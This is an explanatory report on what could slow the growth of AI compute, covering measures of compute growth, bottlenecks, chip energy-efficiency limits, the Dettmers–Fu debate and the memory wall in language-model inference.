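# What could slow the growth of AI compute: chips, algorithms, electric power, money and politics

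## What AI compute is, how fast it grows and what counts as a bottleneck

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. The term also covers the operations those chips perform. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large systems, reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown about 4.1x a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from bigger machines. The largest now hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

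Factories, power grids and budgets are finite, so growth at this pace has to slow at some point. People disagree about what will slow it, when, and by how much. Possible constraints include the physical limits of individual chips, the supply of memory, electricity, money, local opposition and government action. Comparing them requires common units and being clear about which quantity is growing.

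### Units and hardware

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The amount of computation is counted in FLOPs, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second.

Models use FLOP in training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a question. A training run ends after weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. Many chips can do both, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between training and inference.

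Many of the public estimates in this field come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Its data series share definitions, which makes them easier to compare. But because they come from the same source, agreement between two of them is not independent confirmation.

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each is a package of several parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic, and stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. In CoWoS, the version used by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring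 between them.

A data centre houses thousands of these packages in servers, along with the equipment that networks them, cools them and supplies their power. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The whole facility draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips, because the other equipment needs electricity too.

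Chips differ so much in performance that a simple count is misleading, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. This unit is based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In Epoch's sales data, Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15.

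H100-equivalents are based on chip specifications, but real workloads also depend on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an analysis in which capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. For that kind of work, H100-equivalents understate how fast useful capacity has grown. They are still the best common unit for adding up the world's chips, but the totals are imprecise. In most of Epoch's 90% intervals for sales, the upper end is about twice the lower.

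### Three measures of growth

"Growth in AI compute" can refer to the largest training run, the chips added in a period, or all the chips in service, and these grow at different rates.

**The largest training run** is measured by the total FLOP used in the final computation that produces a single model. Epoch estimates that this total has grown about 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest run for which Epoch has published an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

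This series has few recent data points because developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute. Epoch has no estimate for the closed models of 2026, and even its estimates for 2025 can be imprecise. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative" and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Growth of 5x a year is therefore well supported for 2020 to early 2025 but closer to an extrapolation after that.

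The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 likely took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run is therefore weak evidence of a shortage, since the developer may have found a better use for the chips.

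**New capacity** is the computing power of the chips added in a given period, usually estimated from sales. Epoch's latest estimate is that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew at roughly 6x a year, as the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for the new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull in sales between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

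An earlier analysis by Epoch gave 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, and that number still circulates. The difference comes mostly from the period. Epoch fitted one exponential trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so the surge of 2023 steepened the line. Adding up the rows of that dataset shows that sales grew from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 (a slightly incomplete count) to about 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 they grew from 1.36 million to 3.89 million, a factor of 2.9, so a single trend doesn't fit either period very well. Epoch's headline also confused matters by referring to total available capacity, although the regression used quarterly sales.

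**The installed stock** is all the AI chips in service. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The stock in service was about 16 million H100-equivalents if a chip takes one quarter to go from delivery to operation, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that the industry added 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024.

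The total stock of AI compute depends on how much is added each year, but the two can grow at different rates. If cumulative sales tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of those were added that year. If annual additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the total grows 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, and its growth rate then falls gradually towards 2.5x. If factories instead repeat their 2025 output each year, additions stop growing, but the total still rises by two-thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027. Someone who says "compute growth has stopped" may therefore mean only that annual additions are flat, while the number of working chips is still rising fast.

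The largest training run can grow at a different rate from both. If a run grows 5x a year while the stock grows 3x, it must take a larger share of the world's chips, occupy them for longer or use them better. The share can only rise so far, which Epoch illustrates with two developers that together hold 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow little faster than the industry. The leading developers' growth could therefore slow even if every factory and power plant meets its targets.

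### What sets the size of a training run

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average over the run. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for other chips, and while the run recovers from failures.

One million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 35% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six times the estimate for Grok 4. At the same utilisation and duration, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 165,000 H100-equivalents.

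The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is roughly the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100-equivalent is a ratio of 8-bit speeds. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the same machines would deliver about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic if utilisation stayed the same. Estimates of the training run a data centre can host can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on the number format they assume.

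The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents then to 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch's site-by-site data. A later Epoch figure for the largest known site is 1.5 million.

Each of the possible limits on growth acts on one or more of the four factors.

| Factor | In the example | What can hold it back |
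|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 million | Manufacturing, electricity, money, construction time, local opposition, export controls |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 10¹⁵ | Slower improvement in transistors and chip design; little room for still shorter number formats |
| Utilisation | 35% | Slow memory; slow communication between chips and between sites |
| Seconds | 8.64 million | The risk that newer chips or methods overtake a long run before it ends |

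Electricity appears in the first row because it limits how many chips can run at once, but the second factor also affects how much electricity a given amount of compute needs. A million actual H100s, rated at 700 watts each, need about 1.4 gigawatts after doubling for the facility's overhead. B200s are rated at 1,200 watts, but each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in computing capacity, so matching the million H100s takes a little under one gigawatt. Better algorithms and more training data are not in the table. They change what a developer gets from a given number of FLOP, and they can change how many FLOP are worth buying.

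Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too, and total compute can keep growing even if one factor flattens. The length of training runs may be the next to flatten. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and argues on economic grounds that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier developers would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If "a third" means a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, removing it would cut growth from 5x a year to about 2.9x. This figure is rough because the one-third share and the 5x rate cover slightly different periods. Developers could make up the loss with more chips, but the annual growth factor for chips would have to be about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which would increase demand on factories and power supplies.

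### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the constraint that currently limits growth, so only relaxing that constraint would speed growth up. Many things in the AI industry are scarce or expensive without being bottlenecks. Chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", according to Epoch, so adding capacity at any other link does not immediately increase output.

If a company has one million H100-equivalents but enough electricity for 600,000, it can run only 600,000. Buying another 100,000 chips would not let it run any more, but power for another 100,000 would let it run 700,000. Electricity is the bottleneck until the company can power all the chips it owns, and then chips become the bottleneck.

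If the figures were reversed, the company would have powered halls for one million H100-equivalents but chips for only 600,000. A new substation would then add no compute, while each extra chip could be used immediately.

In the first case, where power is the bottleneck, the company could use more efficient chips, but not more of the same kind. Leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a company that replaced its 600,000 H100-equivalents with chips that were 40% more efficient could run 840,000 on the same power supply. In the second case, where chips are the bottleneck, the company can outbid a rival for them. That solves its own problem but leaves the world's total unchanged, so a constraint can limit one firm without limiting the industry, or vice versa.

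Chips can sit idle even where power is available, because installation takes time and, in a market that grows this quickly, a large share of all chips is always new. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and an estimated 12 to 16 million were in operation, but that gap comes from Epoch's assumption about installation time, so it does not measure how many chips lack power. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year spoke of weeks. Idle chips point to a power bottleneck if they stay idle much longer than that for lack of electricity. An empty data center hall doesn't necessarily mean that chips are scarce either, since its chips may be due next month. If a company has both spare chips and spare power, something else is limiting it, perhaps money or customers.

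The bottleneck also changes over time. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, but by the end of 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint.

A constraint can affect growth in four ways, and people arguing about limits often switch between them. At its recent growth rate of 2.5x a year, new capacity would grow 39-fold in four years.

- A **ceiling** is a level that growth cannot pass. Utilisation has one by definition: a run at 35% can gain at most a factor of 2.9 from perfect use of its chips, and it can gain that only once.
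- A **slower growth rate** leaves no fixed maximum, but the loss compounds. At 1.5x a year, four years bring a factor of 5 instead of 39.
- A **delay** shifts the whole path to a later date. If every addition arrives six months late, capacity at any given moment is about 1.6 times lower than it would have been, and the four-year factor is 25. The growth rate itself recovers.
- A **higher price** reduces what a given budget buys. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by around 30% in 2026 by the time Epoch wrote in May, and at that price a fixed budget buys 23% fewer hours. Buyers whose revenue is growing quickly may pay up and carry on, and the extra money gives suppliers a reason to expand.

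One kind of bottleneck can turn into another. If delays get longer with each new generation of data centres, the growth rate falls. A full power grid is a ceiling for a region until a new line opens, and in hindsight it was a delay. So the claim that some input "will run out" is incomplete without a date and the form of the bottleneck (a delay, slower growth or a ceiling).

A slowdown alone doesn't show that there is a bottleneck. Growth in new capacity fell from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x. Demand had jumped from a small base in 2023, so growth would probably have slowed afterwards even with unlimited memory, packaging and power.

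## How much better a single chip can become

Most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger machines, but single chips have improved a great deal too. Liang (2025) estimates in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* that an AI chip could improve 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold in a decade, compared with about 100-fold for an ordinary processor. From 2012 to 2023, the compute used to train leading models grew about 100-million-fold.

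A "better" chip can mean one that performs more FLOP/s in total, per watt or per dollar. A manufacturer can raise the total by putting more silicon in each package, but this does little to help a company short of electricity, which needs more FLOP/s per watt. A company short of money needs more FLOP/s per dollar.

### Where past gains came from

For decades, chips improved mainly because transistors, the electrical switches they use to compute, got smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, the power per square millimetre of chip stays constant, a relationship known as Dennard scaling.

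Suppose the factor is 0.7. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge a component stores per volt) times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7³, or 0.34 of its old value. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power and area both fall to 0.49 of their old values. Twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, then fit in the same space and give off the same heat.

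Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because voltages stopped falling. At very low voltages, a transistor doesn't switch off fully and leaks current. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value, while the number of transistors per square millimetre still doubles. Heat per square millimetre then rises by about 40%, even at an unchanged clock speed. Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly flat and using the extra transistors for units that work in parallel.

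*Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (Electronic Design, 2016) puts the doubling time of peak energy efficiency at about 1.6 years from the first computers until 2000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of 2.7 years since then. Annual growth fell from 54% to 29%. Efficiency still improves as transistors shrink, but each reduction in size brings a smaller gain than it used to.

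AI chips improved faster than that partly because their designers adopted shorter number formats. Neural networks still work when their numbers are rounded, so developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit, and now increasingly 4-bit ones. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier, which implies about 4,800 for a 16-bit one. Peak speed only roughly doubles each time the length is halved, because the rest of the chip doesn't shrink as quickly. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 therefore raised peak speed about eightfold. Only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit, and a 4-bit number already has just 16 possible values.

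Chips also improved through specialised matrix units. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and units such as Nvidia's Tensor Cores carry out a block of these multiplications with one instruction. Many operations then share the circuits that fetch and decode instructions. Designers can introduce such units only once, though they could still trim some overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. Removing more of this overhead would make the chip less flexible, a risk when AI methods change faster than chip designs.

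Chips also got bigger, until they reached the limit of the machines that print them. A lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die measures 814. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, therefore joins two large dies in one package. Manufacturers can add more dies, but the silicon and power needed rise almost in proportion. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, or only 1.25 times per die.

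### The case that chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known version of this case in his essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything humans can. Dettmers is a specialist in short number formats, and his argument about hardware runs as follows:

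1. Useful computation requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but memory becomes relatively more expensive.
2. Graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) reached their best performance per cost around 2018.
3. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. That list is now exhausted, and any further change of format trades speed against memory use.
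4. Better design of whole racks of chips still helps, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. AI needs exponentially more compute for each linear improvement. Better GPUs used to absorb that cost. Without them it falls on the buyer, so scaling has perhaps one or two years left.

The first premise is widely accepted. In *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by 30 researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia and Google, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write that moving data now uses far more energy than arithmetic. But SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, although the delay before data arrives has not improved.

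The second premise is hard to defend as written, because the features in the third premise raised performance per cost after 2018. Dettmers presumably means that the underlying improvement ended and the extra features hid this. A fair test therefore compares chips using the same number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed per inflation-adjusted dollar has grown about 1.4x a year over the long run, but that trend includes years before 2018, so it can't show whether the underlying improvement ended then.

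Prices are a poor measure of physical progress. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, but that price included Nvidia's profit margin, and the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 even though the chips had not become worse. Performance per watt is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the seller's markup.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures that trend in 16-bit arithmetic. It lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt and Meta's in-house chip, the MTIA, at 2.1 × 10¹². The B200 fell short of the trend in 8-bit arithmetic. It performs 2.5 times as many operations as the H100 on 1.7 times the power, a gain of 1.46x per watt, or about 21% a year over the two years between the chips' announcements. If buyers switch to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, the gain is about 2.9x, or 70% a year. Most of Blackwell's improvement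 thus came from the switch to 4-bit arithmetic, a step that chip designers can hardly repeat, as Dettmers argues.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is harder to fit into his account. Nvidia rates it at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed in 4-bit training, so none of that gain comes from a shorter format. Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process (N3) and moves the input and output circuits to separate small dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the two large ones. Gains from new processes recur, but the move to separate dies is mostly a one-time gain. Growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in two years, and Rubin would match that if it drew no more than about 1.8 times the B200's power, or roughly 2,100 watts.

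Google also reports that its seventh-generation TPU, announced in 2025, delivers twice the performance per watt of the sixth and nearly 30 times that of its first cloud TPU of 2018. That is a gain of about 1.6x a year. Google counts 8-bit operations, a format the 2018 chip lacked, but halving the total gain to adjust for that still leaves about 1.5x a year. These are a seller's figures for peak speed, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI chips stopped improving in 2018.

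The fourth premise concerns racks, where recent gains have been very large. Nvidia claims that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the older Hopper generation and cuts the cost per token (a word or fragment of a word) 35-fold. Judging by the B200, peak efficiency explains perhaps a threefold gain. The rest comes from memory, links between chips, software and the choice of a workload that suits the new system. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, warn that comparisons of Hopper and Blackwell are less simple than Nvidia suggests. Gains close to this size can't recur every two years, so Dettmers may be right that racks will soon yield less, but he gives no calculation for his date of 2026 or 2027.

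The last premise doesn't follow from the others. Even if chips stopped improving, compute could still grow as fast as buyers were willing to pay for more of the same chips and the electricity to run them. Dettmers's "one or two years" is therefore a forecast about money and infrastructure.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, state-of-the-art training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of the hardware's peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu expects large gains from better software, from designing chips and software together, and from training in 4-bit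 arithmetic. He also calls models "a lagging indicator", because developers trained today's models on older chips and have yet to show what clusters of more than 100,000 new ones can produce.

Fu's point about utilisation is a good reason to expect more useful compute from existing chips, but it does not refute Dettmers's claim about the chips themselves. Even raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would bring a single fivefold gain, about as much as frontier training runs have grown each year. The lag between chips and models postpones a slowdown without preventing one, though it does weaken Dettmers's argument that disappointing models in 2025 were a sign that scaling was ending.

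The two men debated in January 2026 in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck. According to the episode's description, Dettmers stressed the physical difficulty of moving data, and Fu stressed the performance that existing systems waste. Both can be right, because the easy improvements to the chip may be nearly over while years of software work remain. They differ on how much that work would help. Fu's claim is easier to check because developers can measure utilisation on every run.

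### The physical limit on energy efficiency

Even if engineers keep finding improvements, physics limits how efficient a conventional chip can become. Ho and colleagues estimated that limit for CMOS, the technology behind practically all digital chips today. They added up the two main energy costs of one operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

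Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, each charging one wire. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because they expect it to be negligible in future transistors as long as voltages don't fall too far.

For each quantity they chose a range of values that an ideal chip might reach:

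| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and reliable operation takes at least ten times more |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors; few may switch at once, or control circuits may add many more |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | From today's value to a tenfold improvement |
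| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing between transistors |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Today's chips use about 0.7 |

If we take the geometric midpoint of every range, each of the two energies is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the limit is near 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times. The geometric mean of their results was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, because the larger of the two energies mostly determines the result of each draw. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule for 16-bit arithmetic, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is large, and in their summary they give the possible improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

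The efficiency limit is about 140 times what the B200 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic and about 560 times what it achieves in 4-bit arithmetic. The gap is larger at 4 bits because the estimate assumes that each halving of the number of bits cuts energy to a quarter, while real chips only double their speed. If Rubin is twice as efficient as the B200, its gaps are half as large.

At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 of 2022 would take about 16 years, so chips would reach the limit in the late 2030s. The range of 50 to 1,000 times gives dates from roughly 2034 to 2043. At 21% a year, the rate of improvement from the H100 to the B200, a 207-fold improvement would take 28 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also puts the improvement left in the current technology at about a hundredfold, but it relies on the same estimate, so it isn't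 independent support.

Progress could slow long before chips reach this limit, because Ho and colleagues asked what physics allows rather than what manufacturers plan to build. In the industry roadmap they cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, wire capacitance does not fall, and the voltage is 0.6 volts. Using those values in the formula for wires reduces the energy per charged wire by about 40%, a total gain of only 1.7x. The rest would have to come from designs that charge fewer wires per operation. This is stronger evidence for a slowdown than anything in Dettmers's essay, although it also depends on a forecast.

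The efficiency limit alone doesn't cap training runs at any practical size. At the estimated limit, a year-long run using as much energy as the world used in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Optical, analogue and three-dimensional designs

The estimate covers only conventional digital chips, and several alternatives could in principle do better. Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which would require doubling efficiency every year. The goal is not a forecast, and it includes gains from better algorithms as well as better hardware.

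Three-dimensional designs are the closest to current practice, since high-bandwidth memory already consists of stacked chips. Placing memory directly above or below the processor would shorten the wires that carry data. The main obstacle is heat, because the middle layers of a stack are hard to cool. Chen and colleagues also list power delivery, testing and the share of chips that work as unsolved problems.

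Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous quantities such as electric currents, and many of them compute inside the memory, which avoids moving data. According to Chen and colleagues, in-memory designs already achieve the best energy efficiency and density of computation, but scaling them to larger models is still very difficult. Noise, drift and uneven responses reduce their accuracy, and according to the roadmap these problems are "largely unresolved" for large arrays built with many of the newer memory types.

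Light is better established for carrying data than for computing. Optical links keep their bandwidth over long distances, while Chen and colleagues say only that optical computing elements "may" provide useful operations over time. Any device that improves only arithmetic also has limited benefit. If moving data uses 60% of a system's energy, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would improve efficiency by only 1.7x.

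Reversible computing would recover the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat at each switch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents it as a way forward because conventional chips are "fast approaching practical limits". Reversible computing could go beyond the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, but designers would have to substantially rework their circuits. No one has yet trained a frontier model with any of these approaches, and a new kind of chip would need software and factories, so they are unlikely to have much effect on the growth of compute before the 2030s.

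### What chip efficiency means for electricity

If new compute grows 2.5x a year and chips become 1.4x more efficient, the power needed for each year's additions grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8x a year. If one year's new chips need 10 gigawatts, the next year's need 18, and those added four years later need about 100. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of improvement:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in power for new chips | Power for new chips after four years |
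|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5x a year | 39 times as much |
| 1.2x | 2.1x a year | 19 times |
| 1.4x | 1.8x a year | 10 times |
| 2x | 1.25x a year | 2.4 times |

The 1.4x row may be too optimistic. The 2.5x growth rate is measured in 8-bit operations, so the efficiency gain should be too, and in 8-bit arithmetic the B200 improved on the H100 by only about 1.2x a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and Rubin may bring the average back up. If it doesn't, the chips added four years from now will need almost twice as much power as the usual calculation suggests.

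## Memory and the cost of moving data

A chip can reach its peak speed only if data arrives as fast as the chip can process it. Often the processor has to wait for data because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem called the memory wall. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, rose only 17-fold.

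### The roofline rule

Whether a chip has to wait depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline rule gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

speed = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, reads 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s) from memory. It therefore has to do about 600 operations for each byte it reads to use its full arithmetic speed. A task that does fewer is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up. Tasks that do more are compute-bound and don't benefit from faster memory.

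Language models do both kinds of work. When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all its tokens at once, a phase called prefill. The chip reads each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) once and uses it for many tokens, so prefill is often compute-bound. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token.

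Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits, or one byte, each. The model is dense, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. On one H100 serving one user, the two limits are:

- **Bandwidth:** the chip reads 70 GB per token, and 3.35 TB/s ÷ 70 GB gives about 48 tokens a second.
- **Arithmetic:** each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations per token. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would allow about 14,000 tokens a second.

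The user gets at most 48 tokens a second, and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak FLOP/s. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double the speed of the answer, but even twice the FLOP/s would not make it faster.

Ma and Patterson point out that training is closer to prefill because it also processes many tokens at once. The memory wall therefore mainly limits inference. But it also slows reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from its own answers, because generating those answers requires decoding.

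Many recent models avoid part of the problem by being sparse. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis calculates that GLM-5, a sparse model, reads only about 21 GB per token with 4-bit numbers, so a server with eight B200s and a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s could produce at most 3,047 tokens a second for one user. But the server still has to store every expert, and it reads more of them as the number of users grows because different users' tokens need different experts.

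### Many users and long conversations

Companies narrow the gap between bandwidth and arithmetic by serving many users together, which is called batching. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user's answer. In the example, one user gives an intensity of 2 operations per byte, and 100 users give 200. About 300 users would be enough to keep the H100's arithmetic units busy. Larger batches make better use of the chips, but each user waits longer for the next token, as Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*.

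Each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the answer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. These stored results, called the key-value cache, grow in proportion to the length of the conversation.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. Each token of context then takes about 0.16 MB. The parameters fill 70 GB of the H100's 80 GB of memory, and the remaining 10 GB can hold about 61,000 tokens. If 300 users shared that space equally, each would get about 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

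AI agents need far more memory because instructions and tool output accumulate in their context. Madhavan and colleagues cite a median of about 96,000 tokens at the start of a request in agentic coding. In the example, one context of that length would take up 16 GB, more than a single H100 has left.

Spreading the model over eight H100s provides 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB/s of bandwidth. The table shows the most that such a server could produce if the chips lost no time communicating with each other:

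| Users at once | Context per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 70 GB | 380 | 380 |
| 300 | 1,000 tokens | 119 GB | 225 | 67,000 |
| 36 | 96,000 tokens | 636 GB | 42 | 1,500 |

Thirty-six long conversations fill the server's memory, and it then produces about 2% as many tokens as it does with 300 short ones. Batching can't spread the time spent reading stored context across users, because each user's context is different. The server has to read all 36 contexts to give each user one more token.

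Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 and performs no more FLOP/s, but its memory holds 141 GB and delivers 4.8 TB/s. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9x the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a gain that must come from memory. Bandwidth rose only 1.4x, so the extra capacity probably explains much of the rest. In the example, the space left for conversations would grow from 10 GB to 71 GB.

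Software can also reduce the pressure on memory. DeepSeek's models compress the stored context, and companies can move parts of it to slower, cheaper memory outside the chip. Companies can also run prefill and decode on different servers, each with hardware suited to its phase. The 70-billion-parameter example includes none of these improvements, so a well-run service would do better than the last row of the table shows.

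### Why bandwidth is hard to add

Data enters and leaves a chip through connections along its edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edge. Madhavan and colleagues write that high-bandwidth memory takes up large portions of the edge, because signals between the memory and the chip have to stay clean. Links to other chips must fit along the rest of the edge, so a designer who adds memory connections may have to give up communication with other chips.

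A single die can hardly get any larger. Blackwell joins two dies, but memory can't sit along the sides where they meet, so two dies of the maximum size have twice the area of one but only about 1.5 times the outer edge. Accordingly, the number of memory stacks in Ma and Patterson's list of chip generations rises from five on Hopper to eight on Blackwell, and stays at eight on Rubin.

More bandwidth then has to come from faster stacks. HBM3, the generation of memory used in the H100, delivers up to 819 GB a second per stack. HBM4, introduced in 2026, delivers up to 2,048 GB a second, mostly because each stack has twice as many connections.

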